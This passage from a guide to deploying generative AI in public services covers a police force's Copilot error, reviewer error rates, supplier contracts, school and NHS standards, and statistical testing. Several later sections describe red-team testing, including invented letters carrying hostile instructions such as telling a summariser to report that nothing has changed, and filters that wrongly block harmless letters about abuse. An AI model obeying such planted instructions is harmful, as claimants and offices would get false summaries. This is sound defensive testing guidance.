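Several people had the chance to do that. In August 2026 the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, said it was investigating the conduct of five people over the ban. It alleges that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It is also investigating whether the senior officer who led the work on the report failed to make sure it was accurate, and whether Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, failed to scrutinise it properly. The IOPC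 has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

Cooke's letter helps explain how the false match got past all of them. Some of the report's material had never gone through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander in charge of intelligence didn't help prepare the report. The force had staff who validated information, but the report didn't go to them.

Copilot also made false claims besides the one about the match. The claim about the match reached the safety advisory group too late to affect the original ban, but the Home Affairs Committee found that AI had also supplied some of the questionable information about disorder in Amsterdam in a letter of 10 October, six days before the decision. The committee doesn't identify which of the letter's claims came from AI, so its account doesn't show how much they contributed to the decision.

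The force struggled to explain the error once it was public. Guildford told MPs in December that the match came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search, before correcting himself. Microsoft asked the force for details and could not reproduce the error, which is unsurprising because the same prompt can produce different answers. If the person who ran the search had written "from Copilot" beside the match, the force could have answered the MPs' question correctly the first time. The JC reported that Guildford's temporary successor turned Copilot off until the force had guidelines and better oversight.

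### What the office and its staff should do

The police force had a written policy before it had trained its staff, and somebody used the tool anyway. To avoid this, a benefits office should first choose which tools staff may use, then train staff, and only then allow access.

An organisation using a public tool should first check the terms of service. *AI Insights* warns that free versions often allow only evaluation, and that the vendor may set conditions on how customers use the output. An office that drafts its public leaflets with a free account could be breaking the provider's terms even if every leaflet is correct.

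The Digital Transformation Agency's *Interim guidance on government use of public generative AI tools* (2023) suggested that Australian agencies register and approve staff accounts, give staff a way to report difficulties, and move to commercial arrangements as soon as possible. The advice on accounts is still sound. Registration lets an agency know who to contact when a tool proves unreliable, and staff who have an approved tool have less reason to use an unapproved one on their phones.

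The list of permitted uses should name specific tasks, because a principle such as "use AI responsibly" doesn't help a caseworker decide what is allowed. A rule such as "you may use it to put a published page into plainer English, but not to work out what a claimant is owed" settles most of the cases that will come up. The list can also repeat the ban on entering claimants' letters. For training, the office could give staff ten answers from the approved tool, four of them wrong, ask them to find the errors, and then tell them how many they missed.

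The user's part is more repetitive. The caseworker should open the source for each fact that will leave the office and find the sentence that supports it, without relying on the chatbot's link or its description of the page. If the caseworker cannot find a source for a statement, they should remove it from the letter, however reasonable it sounds. They should also check template letters for bias, since a draft about an adult son moving out might assume that he is working or that the claimant has hidden something. Finally, the caseworker should save the prompt and the answer, note the tool and the date, and mark which parts of the final text came from the chatbot.

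### How many errors reviewers catch

All of this relies on people noticing mistakes, and they aren't very good at it. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Joshua Biro and colleagues had 20 US primary care doctors answer simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent any given faulty draft unedited, and only one addressed all four errors. The experiment was small and involved no real patients, but the task closely resembles a caseworker's, and the doctors were experts in the subject.

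Even a better rate leaves a fair number of errors. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, close to the rate OpenAI reported for the slower version of GPT-5, and reviewers catch 60% of those drafts, then out of every 1,000 drafts, 50 contain a serious error, reviewers stop 30, and 20 (2% of the total) go out.

If caseworkers caught errors only as often as the doctors did, about 33 would go out. To reduce that to one in 1,000, they would have to catch 98% of the errors.

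Adding a second reviewer should help. If two people each caught 60% of the errors independently, only 8 faulty letters would remain. The actual number will probably be higher, because both reviewers are likely to miss the same errors. If a draft omits a rule about adult children, for example, neither of them will discover the omission just by reading the draft.

A better model also reduces errors, but it may make reviewers less careful. If serious errors fell to 2.5% of drafts and reviewers caught only 20% of them, 20 in every 1,000 drafts would still go out with serious errors. Such a large drop in attention is perhaps unlikely, but some drop is plausible because a caseworker would read an average of 39 good drafts for each bad one.

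### Whether "the user must check" is a fair rule

Given these numbers, one could reasonably see the rule as a way to shift blame to staff. The provider warns that its chatbot can make mistakes and the office tells staff to check, so a busy caseworker who misses an error has broken a rule that most people break. The rule may even do harm if managers assume it works and therefore approve riskier uses.

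The usual reply is that the office can restrict the tool to outputs that are easy to check. How easy that is depends mainly on whether the user can compare the output with something, or has to do the work again:

| Output | How to check it | Allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plainer version of a published page | Read the two side by side | Yes |
| Template letter about household changes | Compare it with the published rules, once, before anyone uses it | Yes |
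| Current rate of a benefit | Open the official page | Pointless, since the user could start there |
| What a particular claimant is owed | Work it out again | No |
| Statement that no rule covers a situation | Read all the rules | No |

The template is the best use on this list. The office can have two experienced people spend an hour on a letter that it will send 1,000 times, which it could never do for 1,000 separate drafts. But any error they miss will be in every copy.

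This reply is correct but incomplete. The claim about the West Ham match was very easy to check, and it still ended up in the police report. Even when an office chooses outputs that can be checked, people may not check them, so it also needs a rule that someone else can enforce without knowing the subject. For example, the office could require a source beside every fact in a draft and forbid the person who signs it from approving a fact without one. A manager could apply that rule to the police report in a few minutes without knowing anything about football. A careless caseworker could still paste in the wrong link, so the manager should open a few of them.

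Restricting uses in this way rules out the task on which a caseworker could save the most time, reading long letters, because a summary of a long letter is among the hardest outputs to check. With a public tool, the office loses little by forbidding these summaries, since staff are not allowed to enter the letters anyway.

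## Embedded applications: supplier evidence and the buyer's own tests

An assistant inside the benefits office's own software can summarize real letters, a use the office had to forbid with a public chatbot. The supplier still controls the system prompt, the filters and the model version, while the office controls which files the assistant can search, which optional features are on, and who may use them.

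Neither the supplier nor the office can test the product properly alone. The supplier doesn't know which facts in a letter matter. The office can see that a summary leaves out the son, but it can't tell whether the supplier's instructions, the model or a limit on the length of letters caused the omission.

The office can work around much of this in five steps. It asks the supplier for evidence, writes the important answers into the contract, reviews its file permissions, tests the product on its own letters, and then tries it with a small group of staff. Asking comes first because it takes little effort and may rule a product out. The permissions review has to come before the test because the assistant can already search the office's files during the test.

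### Evidence from the supplier

The UK Government's Playbook advises buyers to start their requirements by stating the problem. For the office, that might be "summarise claimants' letters without leaving out changes that affect an award". A supplier can give a much more useful answer to that than to a general question about accuracy.

| Ask about | An answer the office can use | An answer that should worry it |
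|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Summarising letters for trained staff to check, but not deciding claims | Making the whole organisation more productive |
| Test results | Number and type of documents, what counted as an error, error rate, date and product version | The underlying model's score on a public benchmark |
| Known failures | Often drops details from long letters and misreads handwriting | None |
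| Upstream model | The developer, the model version and any other company that handles the text | A leading language model |
| Notice of changes | A fixed period of notice before a new model, with fresh test results | Continuous improvement |

The row on known failures is probably the most useful to the office. A supplier that has tested its product seriously will have found some failures, so one that reports none either hasn't tested it seriously or isn't disclosing what it found.

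The Playbook also suggests giving suppliers dummy data where possible. The office could send every bidder the same 20 invented letters, including one about a rent increase and a son who has left, and read the summaries before drawing up a shortlist. This should expose the worst products, although 20 letters are too few to estimate an error rate and a bidder could edit the summaries by hand.

### England's standards for products used in schools

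Schools in England can start from the Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, which are mainly for companies that sell to schools and colleges. The department first issued them as "expectations" and updated them a year later, on 19 January 2026, adding material on pupils' cognitive and emotional development, mental health and manipulation.

Many of these products run on another company's model, and only that company can meet some of the standards. But the supplier that deals directly with the school is responsible for ensuring that the companies further up the supply chain meet them. If an AI homework tutor gives a 13-year-old dangerous advice, the school can complain to the tutor's supplier, which can't dismiss the complaint by blaming the model's developer.

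This rule doesn't give the supplier any power over the developer. A small education company may have no access to the model's training or safety tests beyond what the developer publishes, and the developer may promise it very little in its terms. The company can still test the model through its own product, add filters, or choose a different model. The job falls to the supplier under the rule because the school could do almost none of this.

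For products that pupils use, the department expects filtering to be built in. The filter should work throughout a conversation and handle images, misspellings and several languages. It should also work on a pupil's own phone if the pupil signs in with a school account. These requirements address known ways that filters fail. For example, a filter may miss a request spread over ten messages if it checks only the latest one, or a question in Polish if it looks for English words.

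A school can check much of this in an afternoon with a test account. It should also ask legitimate questions, such as a history question about the Opium Wars, because the filter is supposed to consider context and allow them.

The monitoring standard depends on both the supplier and the school. The product has to record prompts and responses, and alert staff when a pupil looks for harmful content or discloses something that suggests they are at risk. During setup, the supplier should require contact details for the school's safeguarding lead, the person responsible for child protection, and confirm them before activating the product. But only the school knows when that person has left or who is reading alerts during the summer holidays. The school's simplest test is to trigger an alert on purpose and see who receives it and how quickly.

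Suppliers must also sufficiently test new versions "or models" before release. The mention of models matters because a supplier can replace the model without changing what users see. Suppliers should tell customers if a modification changes what the product is for, but the standards don't set a notice period for a new model that does the same job. A school that wants time to repeat its own tests needs to ask for it in the contract.

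The standards' main weakness is that they contain few measurable thresholds. A product must block harmful content "effectively and reliably", and its supplier must do "sufficient" testing, but the department gives no figure for either. Teachmate, whose chief executive and chief technology officer worked with the department on the expectations, has announced that its product complies. The product may well comply, but a school can't learn from such an announcement how many harmful requests got through in testing. The department is now working with researchers on practical examples of the standards, according to the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*.

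There is even less about whether answers are right. The product should perform consistently as intended, and suppliers should have evidence for their claims. A school buying an essay-marking tool would still have to test for itself how often the tool gives the wrong mark.

### Two risk assessments for one product in the NHS

The NHS in England instead has separate safety standards for the manufacturer and the organisation using the product. Both standards cover health IT generally, including AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires the hospital, GP practice or care provider to assess and manage the risks of deploying the product.

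The supplier and the buyer assess different things. Suppose an AI scribe sometimes confuses hydralazine, a drug for high blood pressure, with hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. The manufacturer can measure how often this happens and try to reduce it. Only the hospital knows whether a doctor reads the note before it enters the patient's record, or whether a pharmacist would question the drug.

According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of these standards, which date from 2018. In general, this means they must take the standards seriously and need a good reason to depart from them. This duty is weaker than NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* suggests, as it describes the standards to developers as legally required.

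Parliament has since made stronger duties possible. A change that took effect in July 2025 replaced "have regard to" with a duty to comply, and another in February 2026 allowed that duty to cover IT suppliers. NHS England says future revisions of the two standards are likely to use these powers. Until then, a manufacturer's best reason to follow DCB0129 is probably that its NHS customers ask for it.

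NHS England is revising the standards. It held 11 focus groups in 2025, and all of them supported keeping the requirements mandatory. They also identified gaps in the standards' coverage of AI and thought the arrangements for checking compliance were too weak. The public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page. NHS England plans to publish a response with a proposed approach before changing the standards.

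AI scribes have spread quickly. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, had found such errors, and that none of the 27 scribes in use was regulated as a medical device. The 30 suppliers on NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* certify themselves. NHS England does not endorse them and makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. A GP practice that treats the registry as an endorsement has skipped the assessment that DCB0160 requires of it.

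The benefits office could combine the two approaches. Its supplier would be responsible for the companies further up the supply chain, as in education. The office would follow the NHS in writing its own short assessment of what happens when a summary is wrong, including who would notice and how long the claimant might wait for a correction.

### Contract terms

Standard contract terms often exclude a salesperson's answers, so the office should have the ones it relies on written into the contract as obligations. The contract should describe the intended use in words that plainly cover summarising claimants' letters, and should name the upstream model. It should also require the supplier to give notice before changing that model, with enough time for the office to repeat its tests. The supplier can't give notice, though, if the developer changes the model without telling the supplier.

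The supplier should also agree to report serious faults that other customers find. Without this, if a housing department discovers that the assistant ignores the second page of scanned letters, the benefits office has no way of hearing about it. Other useful terms cover access to logs, a deadline for responding to serious faults, and permission to test the product and share the results, which some software licences restrict.

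Since the office will test the product after signing, it needs the right to end the contract without penalty if the product fails. The contract should define failure, or the supplier may argue that six bad summaries out of 200 are normal.

The UK Government suggests that public bodies can also use contracts to obtain the information they need for the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's format for public records such as the one on GOV.UK Chat. Suppliers may find it harder to object to a standard government form than to a buyer's special request.

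A small office may not be able to negotiate any of this with a very large supplier. It can instead buy through a government purchasing agreement, sign for one year rather than three, or choose the supplier whose standard terms come closest to what it needs. If no supplier will promise to notify it of a new model, the office can still repeat a small test every month at its own expense.

### Files that staff could already open

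Microsoft 365 Copilot has the same permissions as its user (Government Digital Service, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025), so in principle it shows a caseworker nothing they couldn't already access.

Many file permissions are wrong. Suppose a manager saved a spreadsheet of staff sickness absence on a shared site in 2019 and made it visible to everyone, because that was the quickest way to give three colleagues access. Nobody else has found it since. A caseworker now asks the assistant who might be free to cover some letters next week, and the answer mentions a colleague's cancer treatment. The access controls have worked as the manager set them, and the caseworker has done nothing wrong.

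The Playbook calls this "over-privileged access" and points out that the problem existed before the AI tool made it worse. It advises organisations to review all their access controls before deployment and to keep reviewing them, because permissions change as people move jobs and create new folders.

The office could begin by listing every site and folder that is open to all staff, and asking each owner whether it should be. Someone should then sign in with accounts for several jobs, such as a new caseworker, a team manager and a temporary clerk, and ask the assistant about salaries, disciplinary cases, medical conditions and claimants' new addresses. If the assistant reveals something that the account holder shouldn't see, the office should correct the permission on the file, because telling staff not to ask such questions would leave the file open.

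It is better to do this before launch than to trace leaks afterwards. In the Government Digital Service's cross-government trial in late 2024, some participants tried Copilot agents that drew on a folder of documents. They found that the agents could not reliably identify exactly which documents they had used.

A full review could take months in an office with 15 years of files. The office could instead switch off the assistant's wider search at first and let it use only the letter the caseworker has opened. The assistant then couldn't look up a claimant's earlier letters, but summarising the current one doesn't require them.

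### What satisfied users can miss

Several UK departments have evaluated Copilot, mostly by asking staff what they thought of it. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, is especially useful because the evaluators also watched a few people work.

The department gave out 1,000 licences for October to December 2024, about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Licence holders kept a diary of their use for a week in November. The evaluators had 300 diaries to analyse, a response rate of 32%. Volunteers wrote 82% of these diaries.

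In these diaries, 72% of people reported being satisfied with Copilot. When the evaluators asked whether they had encountered false or misleading information presented as fact, 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% were unsure. Most of the others didn't answer. Among those who had used Copilot and answered the question, about 29% said yes.

That is a share of people, so the benefits office can't use it to work out how many outputs were wrong. One person may have seen one false statement and another 20. Users could also report only the errors they noticed. The question was about false statements, so they might not have counted a summary that left out the claimant's son.

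The evaluators then gave short invented tasks to 11 people, some with Copilot and some without. A second analyst scored the results for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 1.5 | 5 | 10:47 | 18:30 |
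| Summarising reports | 4 | 2.5 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Writing an email | 4.3 | 4 | 7:30 | 7:43 |

Each average comes from only two or three people, so differences in skill could explain any of them, and the department advises caution. Still, the Excel result shows why a buyer shouldn't rely on user satisfaction. In the diaries, people were satisfied with at least 74% of their uses of Copilot for data analysis and believed it saved them time, but in the observed sessions, those who used it were slower and less accurate than those who didn't.

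The summaries are more encouraging for the benefits office, although comparing two reports is different from finding every relevant change in a claimant's letter. The evaluators left out the most common use in the diaries, transcribing or summarising meetings, because it was impractical to test in these sessions.

Some people also admitted to reviewing outputs less thoroughly if they weren't going to share them, and some had not read the security guidance. Others confused Microsoft 365 Copilot with Copilot Chat, a separate tool available to them.

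A larger survey of users still doesn't measure accuracy. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) drew on 1,716 users and a comparison group of 2,535 other staff, and 85% of users rated the accuracy of its meeting summaries as good or very good. Nobody checked those summaries against what people had said in the meetings. The trial also excluded frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres, so it offers little evidence about work with claimants.

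### An acceptance test with 200 letters

An acceptance test, the buyer's own check that a product is good enough to use, can be a larger version of the trial on a few dozen old letters. The benefits office could draw 200 letters at random from the past year, so that the sample includes the weeks after the annual rent increases as well as quieter periods. Two experienced caseworkers should list the important facts before they see any summaries, because reading a summary first makes them more likely to overlook whatever it leaves out.

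The office also has to decide what counts as a serious error. A sensible definition is an error that could change what the claimant receives, owes or has to do. Leaving out the son would count, but misspelling his name would not. The office should generate each summary only once, using an ordinary caseworker's account and the settings that staff will use, because staff won't have time to repeat a request until the answer looks good.

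Suppose the markers find serious errors in 6 of the 200 summaries, or 3%. Another 200 letters might easily have produced 3 errors or 10, so the office needs a range. A standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true error rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the result, by the test:

|0.03 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 200)

The left side is the gap between the observed rate and the possible true rate. The square root measures how much test results usually vary by chance, and the factor of 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. Solving for *p* gives a range of about 1.4% to 6.4%. If the office handles 12,000 letters a month, the best estimate is 360 summaries with serious errors, but the true figure could reasonably be between about 170 and 770.

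This range matters when the office sets its pass mark. If the mark is 5%, a product with a test result of 3% could have a true error rate above 6%. A careful office would require the whole range to be below 5%, which with 200 letters means finding no more than three errors. The supplier may call this unfair, since a product with a true rate of 3% would usually fail. The office can offer to test more letters. With 24 errors in 800 letters, the rate is still 3%, but the range narrows to between 2.0% and 4.4%, and the product passes.

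If the markers find no errors in 200 summaries, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 180 letters a month.

The range covers only the variation due to chance in which letters were sampled. It doesn't account for errors the markers missed, letters unlike those in the sample, or a later change of model.

The average can also hide errors concentrated in one type of letter. Suppose 40 of the 200 letters reported a change in the household, and five of the six errors were in those. The error rate for such letters would be 12.5%, with a range of about 5% to 26%, against less than 1% for the rest. The office could exclude letters that arrive with a change-of-circumstances form from the assistant's work, and add more letters reporting household changes to the next test. To exclude all letters reporting such changes, somebody would have to read every letter first.

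A fair comparison also needs the caseworkers' own error rate. The office could ask some of them to summarise the same letters unaided, then mix their summaries with the assistant's so that the markers don't know which is which. Rejecting an assistant that makes serious errors in 3% of summaries could still be reasonable even if caseworkers make them in 5%, because a caseworker who leaves the son out of a summary has read the letter and may remember him when writing the reply.

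Finally, the test should include a few invented letters containing hostile instructions, such as a line telling the assistant to report that nothing has changed. The Playbook warns that instructions hidden in an email attachment can affect a model that summarises it. The buyer should score these letters separately because they are not part of the random sample.

### The pilot

The acceptance test measures the product, but the replies claimants receive also depend on how caseworkers use it. In a pilot, perhaps 20 caseworkers would use the assistant on live letters for two months. Some of them should be people who didn't volunteer. Each week, someone outside the group should compare a random sample of the replies with the original letters. If the replies contain serious errors about as often as the summaries did in the test, the caseworkers' checks are catching few of them, even if feedback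 surveys are positive.

The office should also record how long the work takes, including checking. If caseworkers save time only by not reading the letters, the office needs to know before it raises anyone's caseload.

The product may change during the pilot. Microsoft introduced Copilot agents partway through the cross-government trial, and the Government Digital Service left them out of its analysis because they arrived too late. The benefits office should keep such features off, where the settings allow, until it has tested them too. For agents that staff configure themselves, *AI Insights* recommends checking each one before it accesses live data, getting a manager's written approval and adding it to an inventory. It also advises starting with simple, predictable tasks, partly because simpler agents are less vulnerable to changes in the underlying model.

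## API-based systems: tests and safeguards the deployer must build

If the supplier's assistant fails the acceptance test, the benefits office can build its own application on a developer's API. It could then correct the summaries itself, but it would also have to write, test and maintain several parts that a finished product already includes.

### The parts the office has to build

The system prompt is the quickest part to write, but small changes to it can have wide effects. An instruction to list every change in the household may get the model to include the missing son, but it may also lead the model to report changes that the claimant never mentioned. IMDA's Starter Kit therefore advises teams to rerun the full set of tests whenever they change the prompt. It also warns against copying prompts from unverified public libraries, because those prompts may contain hidden malicious instructions.

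Retrieval, the search that finds passages for the model to work from, takes more effort. For GOV.UK Chat, Government Digital Service splits each page into sections and keeps the headings attached. Without its heading, a passage such as "you have one month to tell us" could be about any benefit. The team also reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and weighted each one so that the search favours current and relevant pages, not just those closest in meaning to the question. The benefits office would need something similar if its folder still contained last year's rules.

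The application also has to add any earlier correspondence to each request. The office should include only what the task needs, because everything it adds goes to the developer.

For each letter, the log should contain the request, the retrieved passages, the draft, any filter that stopped it, and the versions of the model and system prompt. Without the versions, nobody can tell later whether a bad draft came from the current system or the previous one. DSIT's record for the 2025 version of GOV.UK Chat gives the model's full version number, which includes a date, so readers know which system the record describes.

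Finally, the office needs a way for people to report errors. A button beside each draft would do for caseworkers, but claimants never see the application, so their letters should include a phone number or address. Staff should be able to trace each report to the matching log entry.

### What developers ask of their API customers

The developer still trains the model, runs general safety tests on it and monitors API use for abuse. The model's safety training carries over to every application that uses the API, but the filters around the developer's own chatbot may not.

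*Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly*, an early 2024 report from the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argued that this gap was dangerous. Most use of generative AI would probably come through applications built by other companies, yet model developers required almost no safeguards in them. Developers told API customers to follow a usage policy, but outsiders couldn't see whether anyone enforced it. People who found an application breaking the policy usually had no easy way to tell the developer, and telling the application's owner might achieve nothing because the owner could be the one breaking the rules.

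The think tank's best example is OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers customised versions of ChatGPT. Hundreds of "AI girlfriend" bots appeared there within two days of its launch, although OpenAI's policy banned them. OpenAI ran that store itself, and it would find an application on somebody else's website harder to police. Microsoft was a partial exception because its Azure OpenAI service came with a compulsory content filter.

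Developers' terms have become stricter since then, at least on paper. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including essential government services, without human review. For consumer-facing uses in fields such as law, healthcare and insurance, Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires customers to have a qualified professional review the output before it reaches the public and to disclose the use of AI. Under OpenAI's terms, the benefits office could lose its access if it let the application decide claims by itself.

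These rules address the complaint that developers asked for too little, but not the complaint about enforcement. They also leave the work to the customer. Neither policy sets a standard for how thorough the review must be, so a caseworker who has two minutes per letter might technically comply.

The Center for American Progress wanted content moderation switched on by default for API customers, who would have to justify turning it off. This would help with careless customers. At the benefits office, a claimant's description of her ex-partner's violence may trigger a filter designed for a public chatbot, but the office could give that as its reason for turning moderation off. The think tank also wanted developers to keep access to the prompts and outputs of customers who do so. An outside company could then read claimants' letters, so the office would have to settle who may read them and for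 how long before asking to turn moderation off. The proposals mainly concern abuse, and none of them would detect that a summary had left out the son.

Besides setting rules, Microsoft gives customers an incentive to add safeguards. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, it defends customers against claims that the output of its AI services infringes copyright, and pays any resulting damages. Customers who configure their own application on Azure OpenAI must meet certain conditions to get this protection. In 2025, they had to instruct the model in the system prompt to avoid infringement, turn on certain filters, including one against jailbreaks, and test the application for copied material. They also had to keep the test report, which Microsoft could ask for if someone sued.

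An office that switches off a filter because it blocks too many letters could therefore lose its legal protection without noticing. Whoever changes the filters should know about the contract terms. Developers revise these terms often, so the office should check the current text before it signs and again before it changes a safeguard.

### What filters miss and what they wrongly block

A rule-based filter looks for fixed words or patterns. It is fast and predictable, but a misspelling can get past it. A classifier is a model that classifies the text, often by scoring it and blocking anything above a threshold.

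GOV.UK Chat uses a rule-based check for personal data in users' questions. The check can recognise a phone number, but it can miss names and illnesses because they have no fixed pattern. DSIT expects the output filter to keep most of the missed details out of answers, but by then the application has already stored the question and sent it to the model.

The other checks use a language model. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (2026), one call to the model decides whether a question is a jailbreak attempt. Another checks the finished answer against numbered rules on matters such as personal data, illegal activity and political rhetoric. This second call returns the numbers of any rules the answer broke, so the team can see why the application blocked it. The team keeps the rules in a private repository, which makes them harder to get round but means outsiders can't judge whether they are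 sensible.

When the team designed the output filter in 2024, it considered making a separate call for each rule, which would have been more transparent and flexible but slower and more expensive. *Output guardrails* explains that the team instead put all the rules into one call and accepted the risk that a complicated prompt would work less well. Early tests of the single call showed good accuracy.

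A filter with good accuracy can still block mostly harmless queries. Suppose an application receives 10,000 queries, of which 50 are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest:

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful queries | 45 | 5 |
| 9,950 harmless queries | 199 | 9,751 |

Of the 244 blocked queries, 199 (82%) are harmless, because harmless queries are much more common than harmful ones. If the team tightened the filter to catch 98% of harmful queries, only one would get through. But if the tighter filter also blocked 5% of harmless queries, almost 500 legitimate questions would go unanswered.

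Wrongful blocks would be more likely for people who write about threats from a partner or thoughts of suicide, because their letters share many words with harmful queries. These people may also need an answer more than most. The benefits office should measure wrongful blocks separately for such letters. It could also pass blocked letters to a caseworker, so that a mistake would delay a reply instead of preventing it.

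The classifier's score often shows how to fix a miss. If the threshold is 0.7 and a harmful message scored 0.65, lowering the threshold slightly would catch it but also block more harmless messages. If the message scored 0.05, the classifier didn't detect the problem at all. Lowering the threshold that far would block nearly everything, so the office would need to add a second filter or switch to a better one.

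Filters also take time. The Government Digital Service reported that GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer in testing, and that people were more satisfied with simulated faster answers. Many chatbots show the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. GOV.UK Chat can't easily do this, because its output filter needs to check the answer before the user sees any of it. The team is considering showing answers this way but expects that it would have to substantially redesign some safeguards.

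### Deciding what counts as a failure

CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a post on a UK government technology blog, introduced a voluntary testing framework for the public sector, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*. The framework has nine modules, which run from checking data to monitoring the live system. Teams choose among them according to the type of system and the harm it could do. The framework is useful for planning the work and deciding who approves the result, but it gives few figures. IMDA's Starter Kit gives more guidance on how large a test should be and how to score it.

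Both recommend setting targets before testing, which requires defining a bad output. The Government Digital Service judged GOV.UK Chat by six criteria: whether answers stuck to the retrieved guidance, addressed the question, were accurate and were complete, and whether the system performed consistently and avoided inappropriate content. Each new version had to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on the others.

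An answer can accurately reflect the guidance the search retrieved and still be wrong, for example if that guidance contains last year's rules. The office would then have to fix the search rather than the prompt.

The office may also have to choose between accuracy and completeness. IMDA suggests that a question-answering tool could prioritize correct answers over complete ones, because users can ask a follow-up question. That is reasonable for a chatbot but not for the office's letters, because a claimant who reads a correct but incomplete letter may not know there is anything else to ask.

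Some failures are too serious to average with the rest. IMDA calls the limits on these "hard-gates". For the benefits office, such failures would include a draft that tells a claimant not to report a change she must report, or one that reveals someone else's address. If even one occurs in testing, the office should delay the release until it has fixed the cause and tested again.

### Building the test set and marking the answers

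The best test questions are ones people have really asked, so the office can reuse the letters from its acceptance test. It should remove the names and have the caseworkers who listed the important facts write a model reply to each. As a rough guide, IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broader one, with more unusual cases when the stakes are higher. Staff should also add questions about this year's rule changes, which last year's letters don't cover, along with letters in poor English and letters that belong to another department.

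The office should keep part of the set away from the people who write the system prompt. Otherwise they may unintentionally adjust the prompt until it works on those particular letters. The GOV.UK Chat team avoids fixes aimed at single questions for a similar reason. Its system covers hundreds of thousands of pages, and every improvement has to work across all of them.

Experts can't mark thousands of answers after every change, so teams often use a second language model as a grader. IMDA notes that these graders can give the same answer different marks on different runs and may give longer answers higher marks. It recommends having experts mark a sample to check the model's marks.

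The office should check both how often the grader agrees with the experts and how many of the bad summaries it catches, using a sample that contains plenty of bad ones. Suppose the experts find 10 bad summaries in a sample of 100, and the grader passes all 90 good ones but catches only 4 of the bad ones. It agrees with the experts 94% of the time but misses most of the bad summaries, so the office would get an error rate of 4% instead of 10%.

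IMDA suggests finding the cause of a poor score by removing one component and rerunning the same test. The office could turn off its privacy filter in a secure test environment and see whether the missing dates return. Testing the parts is also worthwhile when scores are good, because a model can answer correctly even when the search found the wrong page, and may answer incorrectly the next time that happens.

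### Attacking the system

Ordinary test questions show how the application responds to people who use it as intended. In red teaming, testers try to make it fail. They can adapt each message to the last reply, so red teaming is better than a fixed list of questions at finding failures that emerge over a long conversation.

The acceptance test already included letters with hostile instructions. An application that the office builds itself may also read stored rules, emails or web pages. To test for this, IMDA suggests listing every outside source, planting hostile instructions in a few of them, and then making an ordinary request that causes the application to read those sources.

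Public collections of attacks are a quick way to start testing. Advai, a British testing company, used several on CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages people send it on WhatsApp. Advai also had people write 386 attacks for CheckMate, including doctored content and imitations of scams. The public collections gave broad coverage, but IMDA reports that the tailored attacks were essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service.

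### Setting a threshold for release

IMDA advises teams to set the pass mark before they see any results, so that nobody can quietly lower it afterwards. Teams can change the mark, but they should document the evidence for doing so. A team that doesn't know where to set it can compare the application with the staff who do the job now, with similar products or with the application's previous version.

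Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, offers 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of the responses to be safe. An application that answered all of them could pass with 80 unsafe responses. The service's developers accept some failures because no application can resist every clever attack, and most users won't attempt one. They still require an investigation after a single serious failure, such as harmful specialist advice.

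As in the acceptance test, a perfect score leaves some doubt, and a short calculation shows how much. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that 300 independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The application could pass all 300 tests and still fail about 1% of the time. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so the office would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to bring it down to 0.1%.

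The tests also have to be independent, and many aren't. For Fourtitude, a company that builds customer-service chatbots, the testing firm AIDX used a language model to turn 68 questions into 680 hostile prompts. A chatbot that handles one version of a question well will probably handle most of the others. If a chatbot passed all 680 and each counted as a separate test, the formula would put its failure rate at no more than 0.4%. If the rewording added nothing, the test would be equivalent to 68 prompts and the limit would be about 4%. The right limit is probably somewhere in between.

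When the tests are complete, the UK framework calls for the testers to recommend releasing the system, releasing it with conditions, or doing more work. The senior people who answer for the system then decide. The framework also recommends checking before release that staff can override the system and shut it down, and measuring how long a shutdown takes.

### GOV.UK Chat's route to release

GOV.UK Chat took almost three years to get from its first prototype to all users of the GOV.UK app. Nearly 70% of the people who tried it in 2023 found it useful, but the tests also revealed problems with accuracy and safety. The Government Digital Service (GDS) kept the tool in limited trials while working on these problems.

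| Stage | Use |
|---|---|
| Prototype, from July 2023 | Early tests with small groups |
| Website pilot, from 2024 | 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks |
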